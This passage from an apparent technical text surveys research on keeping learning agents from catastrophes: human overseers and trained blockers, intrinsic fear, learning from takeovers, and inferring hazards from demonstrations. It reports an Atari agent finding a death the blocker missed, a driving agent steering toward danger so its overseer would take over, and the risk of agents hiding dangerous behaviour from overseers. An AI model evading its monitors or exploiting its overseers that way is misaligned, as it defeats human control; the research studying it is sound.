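A person watching an agent can stop dangers that are missing from a shield's model, because people recognise many hazards on sight. But an agent may need 100 million steps to learn a video game, which is more than anyone can watch. In their 2017 experiment, Saunders and colleagues therefore had a person watch for a few hours and then trained a program to take over.

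### A few hours of watching

In this scheme, a human overseer checks each action the agent proposes before it reaches the environment. If the overseer considers the action catastrophic, they replace it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty. The computer records each state, the proposed action, and whether the overseer blocked it. A classifier called a blocker is then trained on these records to imitate the overseer's decisions. Once the blocker performs well on held-out records, it permanently replaces the overseer.

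The records contain examples of danger but no accidents, because the overseer's prediction of what a blocked action would have done takes the place of an observed outcome. The agent still has to attempt the action before the overseer can block it.

Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. Two of the researchers acted as overseers while a new agent played a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. The blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

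Missing a danger is far worse than raising a false alarm, so the researchers made the blocker stop even slightly suspicious actions, as long as the agent could still learn the game.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the blocker oversaw them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, agents with oversight died at a rate of 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without it. That rate is fifty times lower, but it still amounts to about 100 deaths in a million frames.

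The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers used it on other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Such an agent tests the blocker better than a careful one, which rarely tries to enter the zone. But the forbidden zone in Pong is a fixed strip of the screen, which is about as easy to recognise as a hazard can be.

### How an agent got past its blocker

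The result in Road Runner came from a second attempt. Agents in this game tend to discover that dying at the right moment sends them back to repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than on the second. The blocker therefore has to prevent deaths that would raise the agent's score.

The first blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare until the agent found another version after 16 million frames. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker did not intervene, presumably because this position was unlike anything in its training data. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

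Saunders and colleagues found mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames used to train the blocker. Correcting the labels took 20 minutes, and retraining the blocker on them cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so the mistakes had contributed a good deal to the failure.

The agent got past the blocker for much the same reason that planners exploit errors in a world model. It tried things and repeated whatever scored well, including deaths that the blocker failed to recognise. Testing the blocker on held-out records could not have revealed the problem, because those records came from an agent that had not yet learned to get past the blocker. The researchers suggest bringing the human back for further sessions as the agent's behaviour changes.

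### Why penalties wear off

The researchers also trained agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked after the human left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole game, so it could never gain by causing a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm limited every reward to plus or minus 1, which ruled out a penalty that large. Catastrophes became much rarer in all three games but did not stop.

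In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once the agent avoids the bottom of the screen, it stops collecting examples of what happens there. Training keeps changing the network's parameters to improve the rest of its play, until the agent no longer avoids the bottom of the screen and has to relearn to do so.

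Another possible explanation was that the agent might sometimes have picked a bad action by chance, because it chose its actions at random according to probabilities set by its network. To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers took a trained Pong agent, left the blocker on, and counted how many catastrophes the agent attempted per game. They compared the results with learning on or off, and with random choice on or off.

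| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness alone did not reduce the attempts. Switching off learning alone cut them by three quarters, and doing both eliminated them. While the agent was still learning, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten, long after it had mastered the game.

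Saunders and colleagues leave the blocker on permanently so that it can stop the agent whenever the agent forgets to avoid a dangerous action. An engineer could instead freeze the agent once it behaves well, but the agent would then learn nothing more about its task.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, address forgetting within the agent itself. They note that a self-driving car with this problem would occasionally have to hit pedestrians to remember to avoid them.

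Their agent has a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow state s within a fixed number of steps, called the fear radius. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the program puts the states just before it into a danger store and the earlier states of that attempt into a safe store, and it trains the fear model on equal numbers from both. The danger store keeps its contents, so the fear model continues to train on examples of danger after the agent has stopped producing them.

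The agent itself uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and λ sets the strength of the fear. Without the last term, this is ordinary Q-learning.

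In one test, an agent on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. An ordinary agent quickly learned to stop in time, then gradually went back to always walking uphill and fell again. Agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari game Asteroids, the agent with a fear model lost fewer lives and scored more. In Seaquest, another Atari game, it scored more but died about as often, perhaps because it had found a way to score points by losing lives.

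The fear radius has to extend back to before failure becomes unavoidable. When the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, a radius of 5 steps often failed, because the pole was already certain to fall by the time the fear model reacted. A radius of 20 steps gave the agent time to correct itself.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that fear reduces reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters dangerous states. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate fear model, a best policy that spends a share ε of its time in dangerous states loses at most λε in average reward. But the danger store is empty until the first catastrophe, so the method prevents repeated accidents but not the first. An overseer could in principle fill the store with blocked actions before any catastrophe happens.

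### What each example of danger costs

Human oversight avoids the first accident but takes a lot of work. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time C with the formula

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of dangerous examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to view for each dangerous one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Multiplying these gives about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

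The ratio ρ was that low only because a new agent constantly attempts catastrophes. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the overseers had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching, or 22 hours per example instead of a little over two minutes.

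The safer the agent, the more human oversight it takes to learn what endangers it. A well-behaved agent is the sensible starting point for a delivery robot in a real building, but its overseer could watch for months and see almost nothing worth blocking. An agent that learns quickly causes the same problem, because it soon stops attempting the dangerous actions that the blocker needs as training examples.

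Hazards that are hard to reach also increase the time humans must spend overseeing the agent. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can die by walking off a ledge, and the learning algorithms of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to find every room with ledges. The researchers estimated that overseeing this training would take at least a year. At the Pong experiment's rate of 0.8 seconds per observation, it would take two and a half years without a break.

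Lowering any factor in the formula would help, but t cannot fall much below 0.1 seconds because people cannot judge an observation much faster than that. A classifier that learns from fewer examples would lower N, and overseers might help it do so by explaining why an action is dangerous. An agent that looks for catastrophes early in training would lower ρ, but it would also give the overseer many more chances to miss one.

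Another option is to call the person back only when the agent approaches danger or enters an unfamiliar area. This requires a detector that never misses a new hazard, which the theorems about asking a mentor also assume.

### Looking ahead

A catastrophe is locally avoidable if the agent can still prevent it at the last moment, as when the Pong paddle moves up just before it enters the forbidden zone. A non-local catastrophe becomes unavoidable earlier, when the agent enters a doomed state. For example, a blocker that reacts at the last moment cannot prevent a crash if the car needs 40 metres to stop. Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes, so their overseers had to recognise danger but did not need to play the game well.

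*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combines a blocker with a learned world model. Before each action, an ensemble of four world models simulates the agent's current policy over the next several steps, and four blockers estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each step. If the highest average estimate exceeds a threshold, a planner replaces the action with one from a simulated rollout that looks safer.

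The blocker then needs to recognise only the catastrophe itself, because the world model predicts whether the agent is heading for it. A model that has learned how an object moves through open space may predict that the object will reach an obstacle it has never touched. This is close to the 2017 paper's idea of learning about catastrophes from safe experience, except that a person judges that touching the obstacle is bad.

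Two versions of a simulated task show why looking several steps ahead matters. In both, a puck has to reach a target without entering a black area, and its top speed is 0.025 units per step. The puck can stop within one step in the first version, but in the second it can slow down by only 0.002 per step, so it needs about a dozen steps and 0.15 units to stop from top speed. At that speed, looking one step ahead covers only 0.025 units of its path, while the ten steps used by Xu and colleagues cover 0.25, which leaves enough room to brake.

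The experiments covered both puck tasks and three others, including one in which a four-legged robot had to run between two barriers, with five training runs per task. A blocker without look-ahead worked in the puck task where the puck can stop at once. In the other four tasks, it led to fewer catastrophes than having no blocker but failed to keep the agent safe. The look-ahead method reduced both kinds of catastrophe, to nearly but not quite zero in the puck tasks.

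Labeling took the overseer about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for the four-legged robot, at 0.1 seconds per label. To keep dangerous examples common, the researchers hid the penalty for hitting obstacles, so that the agent would not learn to avoid them, and sometimes started the agent beside one. Both methods lower ρ and are harmless in a simulator, but with a real robot near a stairwell, only the overseer's reflexes would prevent a fall.

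The experiments don't show whether safe experience alone would have been enough, because blocker errors sometimes let the agent reach the obstacle during training. Someone also has to choose how far to look ahead, which requires knowing roughly how early the danger begins. Looking further ahead than necessary made little difference.

Xu and colleagues also stored safe and unsafe experiences separately and trained on equal numbers of each, which they say reduced forgetting. Lipton and colleagues had earlier tried replaying catastrophic states more often and found no improvement. The two groups used different algorithms and tasks, so it isn't clear when replaying dangerous experiences helps.

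### Learning from takeovers

An overseer who takes the controls for a few seconds also shows the agent what to do. In *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a simulated drone learned to fly between walls and buckets from takeovers alone, with no collisions in its training data. It lost points for every step under the expert's control and learned to imitate the expert's actions during those steps.

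The researchers then tested the drone without the expert on ten new obstacle courses and recorded no collisions. A drone trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which did learn from crashing, collided in 22.5% of its tests. A third drone, which had only imitated complete expert flights, collided in 40%.

A drone that lost points for takeovers but did not imitate the expert still collided in 42% of the tests. It had learned to avoid danger while the expert was there, but not how to get out of the situations in which the expert had always taken over.

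The expert in these simulations was a program that combined a route planner with a classifier trained on human takeovers. It prevented about 95% of collisions, and the researchers deleted the other 5% from the training data. Collisions therefore did happen during training, although the drone never learned from them. The final result also comes from at most 50 flights. By the rule of three, even 50 flights without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of about 6%.

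Wang and colleagues then trained a real drone among foam pillars, starting from the policy learned in simulation and 100,000 frames of human piloting. Takeovers became much less frequent but remained more common than in simulation, partly because the drone's decisions lagged behind its cameras by up to 0.4 seconds. They never tested this drone without a human ready to intervene, because they considered doing so unsafe.

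### Sharing the wheel

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), a person uses a steering wheel to take over a simulated car whenever it seems about to do something dangerous. The agent receives no reward from the simulator. It learns to prefer the person's actions to its own where the two differ, and to need fewer takeovers.

Training lasted about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, of which the person drove 8,316. There were about 30 safety violations, mostly collisions with cars or obstacles, compared with about 2,770 for the best agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. But that agent trained for a million steps, so the rate was 1.0 violations per thousand steps with the person and 2.8 without. Most of the reduction in violations came from faster learning, and less from the person preventing crashes.

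The two trained agents drove about equally well. On new roads, the copilot-trained agent reached its destination 83% of the time, with 0.79 violations per trip, and the other agent did so 82% of the time, with 0.73. The human expert had 0.16 violations per trip. Li and colleagues note that their agent drove slowly and often gave way, probably because people tend to brake when they intervene.

The agent in this experiment also learned to misuse its overseer. When takeovers carried no penalty, it learned to drive straight for the edge of the road, because the person would then take over and drive well. It failed every test when driving without the overseer. When every takeover carried the same penalty, the agent learned not to move at all. People react late, so the penalty sometimes fell on an action that was already correcting the mistake. The researchers solved this by making the penalty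 depend on how much the agent's action differed from the person's.

An agent rewarded for finishing a task may also learn to avoid interruptions, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some algorithms, including Q-learning, can learn to neither seek nor avoid interruptions. Copilot training deliberately gives up this neutrality, since the agent is supposed to avoid takeovers by driving well. But it might also avoid takeovers by making dangerous driving harder for the person to notice.

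### What changed in 2025 and 2026

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gets more training data from each takeover. The overseer's screen shows the car's predicted path for the next second, so the person doesn't have to guess where it is going. If the person takes over, the program assumes that the same correction would also have been right at the next few predicted positions and trains the agent on those too. The agent therefore also learns about dangerous states that the car never entered. Four predicted steps worked best for driving. Beyond that, the person's initial action was less and less likely to suit the later positions.

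| Training method | Total steps | Steps driven by a human | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, original experiment | 30,000 | 8,316 | 83% |
| The same method, rerun by Cai and colleagues | 10,000 | 6,300 | 11% |
| Cai and colleagues | 10,000 | 2,900 | 76% |

The new method took 12 minutes, so it made human time much more productive. But about a quarter of the agent's trips still failed, so it was not reliable enough for a task where even one crash is unacceptable. The human expert in this test succeeded on 95% of trips. Cai and colleagues worked only in simulation and assumed that the person always knows the right correction.

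Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, use takeovers to train a world model, in this case for a real robot hand with 16 joints. The operator presses a foot pedal to take control when the hand is about to leave its permitted area or is losing its grip on an object. The world model learns to predict the next state, the reward, whether the attempt will end, and whether the operator will be in control at the next step. The robot then favours actions with a high value of

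J = r̂ − d̂ − 0.4p̂ − u,

where r̂ is the predicted reward, d̂ is the probability that the attempt ends, p̂ is the probability of a takeover, and u measures how much five models of the next state disagree. Operators usually step in before a failure, so p̂ rises earlier than d̂ and gives the robot more warning.

Success rates on five tasks ranged from 85% to 100%, compared with 60% to 83% for a similar system without a world model. In the drawer-opening task, the operator took 1.8% of the steps at the end of training, compared with 11.3% for the other system. When Yin and colleagues removed the takeover penalty but kept the rest of the world model, the robot took longer to stop needing help.

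The evidence is still limited. Each method was trained only once per task, and the only operator knew which method was running. Even the perfect score comes from only 30 attempts, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. Dropping a cube is also much less serious than a catastrophe.

The model learns when this operator would step in, but not what would have happened otherwise. Its predictions reflect how cautious the operator is, so they might need recalibrating for someone more or less careful. If the operator does not recognise a hazard, the model receives no warning of it.

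Takeovers can also correct a world model's predictions. *WALL-SS* (2026) describes how a model trained almost entirely on successful grasps can learn to predict that closing the gripper always lifts the object. The paper proposes adding training data that pairs the robot's mistake with a human correction from nearly the same starting position. Because the two actions lead to different outcomes, the model can't fit both examples if it ignores the action. But the robot has to make the mistake to record its outcome, so this only works for failures that people can tolerate.

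Human corrections are not always good examples for an agent to copy. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, treats human takeovers as a mixture of good and bad, and cites evidence that a mismatch between the operator's hand and the robot's can cause sudden jumps. One way around this, described in *UniIntervene++*'s (2026) review of earlier methods, is to treat the start of a takeover as a negative reward. The agent then learns that something was wrong without assuming that the human's next actions were right.

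Other researchers are automating the overseer, as the 2017 experiment did. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a learned module detects signs that an attempt is going badly and starts a recovery, and the human handles the cases it cannot resolve. *Training in Deployment* (2026) keeps a human overseer while a robot works and learns, and reports fewer interventions and better unaided performance on four real manipulation tasks.

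According to *Physical AI* (2026), a falling takeover rate need not mean improvement if failures increase, so engineers should also record what triggered each takeover, what the robot had proposed to do and how the attempt ended. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* adds that people may spend less time at the controls but more on demonstrations, labels and audits. The takeover rate also leaves out time spent watching, since an operator who intervenes on 2% of steps may still have to watch all of them.

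## Inference from demonstrations: hazards revealed by what careful people avoid

People reveal hazards by going about their work, even when they aren't supervising a robot. Suppose an office corridor has a rotten floorboard that a robot's cameras can't detect. The staff know about it and take a longer route through the next room. Recordings of their walks are safe-only data, because nobody steps on the board. But if the robot's model includes where the staff were going and their usual preference for short routes, it can treat the detour as evidence that something is wrong with the corridor.

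In constraint inference, researchers watch people who obey a rule to work out which states or actions it forbids. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes a method that generates trajectories scoring lower than the demonstrators' own on whatever they were trying to minimise. If the demonstrators chose the safe trajectory with the lowest score, every trajectory that scores lower must break the rule somewhere. To use the method, researchers must know what the demonstrators were trying to minimise and how the system moves.

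### How much a detour proves

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how strongly a detour supports a hazard. They assume that people usually choose good routes but sometimes choose worse ones. If R(ξ) is the reward of a route ξ, its probability is

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted routes. A constraint removes routes from that sum, which makes the remaining ones more probable.

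Suppose the corridor takes 6 steps, the detour takes 10, and the reward is minus the number of steps. The probability of the detour is e⁻¹⁰/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰), or about 1.8%, without a hazard, and 100% if a hazard closes the corridor. One recorded detour therefore multiplies the odds of a hazard by about 56, and three independent detours multiply them by about 170,000. If one corridor in a thousand has such a hazard, the odds of a hazard after three detours are about 170 to 1.

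If we add a third route, 30 steps long, through a storeroom, the formula predicts that people will take it about once in 27 billion trips, even if the storeroom is safe. Closing this route barely changes the probability of the recorded trips, so the ratio is almost exactly 1. The storeroom's absence from the recordings is therefore almost no evidence about whether it is dangerous.

Scobee and Sastry encountered this problem in a simulated 9×9 grid, where demonstrators travelled from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. One rule forbade diagonal moves up and to the left. The algorithm did not infer this rule from 100 demonstrations because nobody heading right would have made such a move anyway.

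### Choosing among the explanations

Many rules can explain the same detour. If even one demonstration breaks a rule, that rule's likelihood is zero. Among the remaining rules, likelihood rises with the number of attractive routes a rule forbids. The rule with the highest likelihood therefore forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do, including entering the storeroom.

To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time, each forbidding a single state, action or feature of the environment. They pick the one that removes the most probability, and stop when another would bring the predicted routes only slightly closer to the real ones. After any number of rounds, the chosen constraints remove at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that explicitly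 penalizes each added constraint.

The researchers also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. To learn what the volunteers preferred, the researchers first recorded walks across the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, although it missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three others.

A hazard is harder to pinpoint when all the demonstrators have the same destination. If they all take a detour around a corridor, the hazard could be anywhere in it, so every floorboard is equally suspect. If someone else walks halfway along the corridor to a printer, that rules out the boards up to the printer. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) combines several tasks in this way and gives conditions under which the learned constraint also keeps an agent safe on new tasks,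 though the analysis ignores errors due to limited data.

An agent can also ask for the demonstrations it needs. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses start and end points for the next demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the constraint, and tests this on a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm. In the office, the robot could ask a colleague to walk between two places on either side of the storeroom, so that the shortest route goes through it. A detour would then suggest that the storeroom is hazardous.

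### The demonstrator's doomed states

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that under ideal conditions, constraint inference recovers both failures and doomed states, from which failure is unavoidable. Someone who never fails never enters a doomed state, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish doomed states from failures. In simulations with about 200 demonstrations of driving around a circular obstacle, the inferred region was larger for a sluggish car than for an agile one. Both regions resembled the doomed states that the researchers calculated directly from the obstacle's position.

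This gives an agent earlier warning than a map of the obstacle would, but the warning is specific to the demonstrator's machine. In the braking example from the discussion of shields, a car at speed 4 needs 6 free cells to stop with good brakes and 16 with faulty ones. If a car with faulty brakes learned from one with good brakes and only checked whether its next state was forbidden, it would brake too late.

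A car that plans ahead with a model of its own brakes avoids this problem. But if it learned from demonstrations by a more sluggish car, it will stay further from the wall than it needs to. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from machines that move differently and forbidding only the states that all of them avoid.

### When nobody knows what the demonstrators wanted

A driver may turn left to avoid a hazard ahead or because home is on the left. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) allows each demonstrator to have a different, unknown goal, as long as they all respect the same limits. Each limit caps the expected total of some quantity, such as time spent too close to another car, with later amounts counting for less. The quantity must be a weighted sum of measured features.

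If two policies both stay within a limit ξ, then so does any mixture of them, since

λJ(π₁) + (1 − λ)J(π₂) ≤ ξ,

where J is a policy's expected cost and λ is the probability of following the first one. The cost depends only on the features, so any other policy with the same expected features as a mixture is safe too.

Suppose one demonstrator averages 10 seconds per trip beside the stairwell and none beside the fire door, while another averages none beside the stairwell and 20 seconds beside the fire door. A policy that averages 5 seconds beside the stairwell and 10 beside the fire door is certified as safe, but one that averages 10 and 20 isn't. A policy that avoids both places isn't certified either, because the data are consistent with a rule that requires people to go there. Lindner and colleagues prove that certifying any larger set of policies would require further assumptions.

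Mixing policies is different from averaging actions. If one person passes a pillar on the left and another on the right, choosing between them at random is safe, but averaging their steering leads into the pillar. The method can distinguish the mixture from the collision only if the features represent the collision. If the only feature were the average distance from the left wall, hitting the pillar would have the same feature value as the mixture, and the theorem would no longer apply. In the driving tests, the features included indicators for crashing and leaving the road, so somebody had already listed those dangers.

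The certificate also depends on accurate averages. With 10 features, three limits, 200 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula requires about 47 million recorded trips from each demonstrator for 95% confidence that a certified policy exceeds no limit by more than 0.01. Fewer trips may be enough in practice, but an excess of 0.01 could still mean a crash on one trip in a hundred.

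The experiments worked with far less data. On 10×10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells, the method consistently produced safe policies, even after the researchers changed the goals or the way the agent moved. Methods that inferred a reward instead of constraints often produced unsafe policies. In a driving simulator, the car learned from left and right turns, then safely drove straight across the intersection. It also stayed safe when aggressive traffic replaced cautious traffic. About 200 demonstrations were enough for good performance, but when the planner found no policy within the certified set, the car waited at the intersection.

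*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) handles mixed motives differently. It groups demonstrators by their apparent preferences and learns a separate reward for each group while inferring the constraints that all the groups share.

### Staying close to what people did

A cruder rule is to treat everything similar to the demonstrations as safe and everything else as unsafe, without inferring what people wanted. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, turn this rule into a safety filter that works from camera images and learns only from data that the person collecting it considered safe.

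The filter needs examples of unsafe states, so the researchers make them up. They first train a model of which actions the demonstrators tend to take in each state. Then they try random actions in the demonstrated states, keep those that the demonstrators would be unlikely to take, and use a learned world model to predict where each would lead one step later. A neural network B learns to give positive values to the demonstrated states and negative values to the invented ones. It also learns to satisfy

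dB/dt + γ(B) ≥ 0

on the demonstrations, where γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The closer B gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so the agent has to slow its approach to the edge of familiar territory. At each step the filter picks the action closest to the planned one that meets this condition.

The first test used a robot in a room with a square obstacle, and the second used a car in a corridor with four right-angle turns. In both, the controller steered forward or towards a goal, and only the filter handled safety. The table gives the share of time spent in collision or, for the robot, outside the room.

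| Filter | Robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Disagreement among several world models, best setting | 42.9% | 78.6% |
| Only actions the demonstrators were likely to take, strictest setting | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The result in the second row counts against agents that rely on disagreement between models to detect the unknown, as Kidambi and colleagues' pessimistic agent does. This filter may have done poorly partly because it let the planned action through whenever none of 200 random alternatives passed its test. The barrier function did much better, but the robot still spent 1.6% of a 50-second drive, or 0.8 seconds, against a wall. Castañeda and colleagues note that they have no proof that the barrier-function filter keeps the system near its data. Their robot data were also free of collisions only because they drove the simulated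 robot at random and discarded the runs that broke the rules.

The rule forbids a lot of useful behaviour. A robot that learned from people who never entered the storeroom would have to stay out of it, even though constraint inference finds no evidence that the storeroom is hazardous. The rule could do more harm in emergencies. Careful drivers seldom brake hard, so a filter trained on their data might treat hard braking as unfamiliar and block it when the car needs to stop quickly.

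*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) combines a barrier function with constraint inference to make the filter less restrictive. The method compares the demonstrations with a known controller that ignores safety, and treats a state as unsafe if that controller would enter it but the demonstrator doesn't. In four simulated tasks, it worked better than the method of Castañeda and colleagues and about as well as a filter trained with correct safety labels. The demonstrators in these tests were programs that departed from the known controller only for safety, as the method assumes, whereas people also depart from it for other reasons.

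Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) learn a barrier function while the robot practises (*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*). They treat all the expert's states as safe and all the robot's own states as unsafe, so they need neither safety labels nor a record of the expert's actions. In simulation, this reduced collisions during practice but did not rule them out. They also tested the method on a real robot avoiding obstacles in new positions.

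Robots can also learn from one another's demonstrations. If one robot's safety filter changes its course, another can infer the constraint that caused the change. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that its method for doing this converges under certain conditions, and tests it on four-legged robots.

### Predicting the shortcut that nobody took

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) uses a learned world model to find the shortcuts that demonstrators passed up. The method takes a short stretch of a demonstration, adds random noise to the actions, and uses the same model to predict the results of both the original and the altered actions. Each version's score includes an estimate of the reward still to come. If the altered version scores higher, a neural network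 learns to classify it as a violation.

If the expert's trajectory is the best one allowed and the predictions are exact, any altered version that does better must break the constraint at some step. Otherwise, the expert's trajectory would not have been the best one allowed.

The world model's predictions are inexact, and they are least reliable away from the demonstrations, where the altered versions go. If the model overestimates the benefit of a harmless swerve, the agent learns to avoid something safe. Underestimating the benefit of a dangerous shortcut is a worse mistake because it leaves the hazard undiscovered.

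Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four mazes and five simulated robot tasks. In the mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best earlier method, which also learned from data that could include violations, scored 0.43. In the robot tasks, violations fell by 35% to 97% compared with that method. On one task they dropped from 88 to 3 steps per thousand, and on another from 111 to 18. Even these lower rates would be far too high if each violation were a catastrophe. The main version of the method assumes the reward is known, but the researchers also consider a case where it isn't.

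### Habits, mistakes and blind spots

The 170,000-to-1 calculation considers only one alternative to a hazard, that people chose freely between the two routes. Perhaps they walk through the next room because the coffee machine is there. That explanation also gives the detour a probability of 100%, so the robot can't distinguish it from a hazard by recording more detours. It can do so only with prior knowledge or a different kind of demonstration. The three detours also may not be independent. If two of the people were following the first, the ratio is 56 to 1.

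Demonstrators' habits make the robot too cautious, which usually only slows it down. Their ignorance of a hazard is more dangerous. Suppose people walked straight over a spot in last week's demonstrations, and a technician removed the floor panel there this morning. The inference then gives a hazard at that spot a likelihood of zero, so the robot is worse informed than it would be with no data.

The same thing happens when everybody overlooks the same hazard or has been lucky. A board that breaks once in 10,000 steps will probably survive a thousand walks. A board that holds a person may also break under a heavier robot. Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so one careless walker who crosses safely is enough to keep it from learning the hazard, no matter how many others take a detour. They suggest relaxing this requirement in future work.

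### Small errors that grow

A robot could copy what people do without inferring which hazards they are avoiding. In this approach, called behaviour cloning, a network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation. Small errors take the robot off the demonstrated path, where it has less data and makes larger errors. If each step multiplied the deviation by 1.1, one millimetre would become almost 14 metres after 100 steps, which is ten seconds at ten steps per second.

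In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that exponential growth of this kind can happen even in systems where disturbances normally die out on their own, if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. They also prove that in unstable systems, no algorithm that learns only from recordings of the expert can avoid it in the worst case.

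The proof's main idea is to construct two systems that a learner can't distinguish using the recordings. The expert's corrections for one system would destabilise the other, and the expert stays so close to the intended path that the recordings contain little evidence of which corrections are right. The robot has much the same problem with two world models that make the same predictions about every corridor but different predictions about the stairwell.

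Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary cloning can avoid this growth in errors if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. In simulation, it also helped to carry out several predicted actions in a row before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. Near a stairwell, however, spreading out the demonstrations requires someone to go closer to the edge.

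Efficient demonstrators also leave little room for error. The shortest detour passes right beside the hazard, which helps constraint inference locate it but makes it risky to try to copy the path exactly. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) warns that any departure from the expert in an unsafe direction can lead to a violation.

### Detecting failure from successes alone

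A robot using a copied policy needs a way to detect when the policy goes wrong. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train a detector on successful attempts only. At each moment, it scores how unusual the robot's observations or planned actions are, and it raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold that changes over the course of the task.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the alarm threshold using scores from past successes. If conditions stay the same, at most a chosen share of successful attempts will set off a false alarm. The method gives no such limit for missed failures because it uses no data from failures.

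Of several ways of computing the score, the best one for each task had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots that folded towels and wiped up spills. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would give 50%. When the robots started with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, most detectors did worse with their original thresholds, and sometimes flagged most attempts as failures, including nearly all the successes. Resetting the threshold helped, but required successful attempts in the new conditions.

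Many of the alarms came at the moment something visibly went wrong, such as an object slipping from the gripper. That is early enough to pick the object up and try again, but too late for a robot whose front wheels have just passed the top step of a staircase.

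## Simulator experiments: practising catastrophes elsewhere and transferring the lesson

Training a detector only on successes puts no bound on how many failures it will miss. A simulator can supply examples of failure for training. A simulated robot can drive off the top step thousands of times using only some computing time, and an engineer can then transfer what it has learned to a robot in the real building, which must not fall even once.

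Designs differ in what they transfer from the simulator to the real world. Engineers can transfer the policy, so that the robot repeats in the real world whatever worked in the simulator. They can instead transfer only an estimate of how dangerous each action is, which restrains the robot while it learns a new task. Or they can transfer a whole world model, which the robot uses to make new plans, taking more care where the model's predictions are uncertain. Researchers had tried all three by the end of 2020, mostly with a second simulated environment in place of the real world.

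### A policy in an unfamiliar layout

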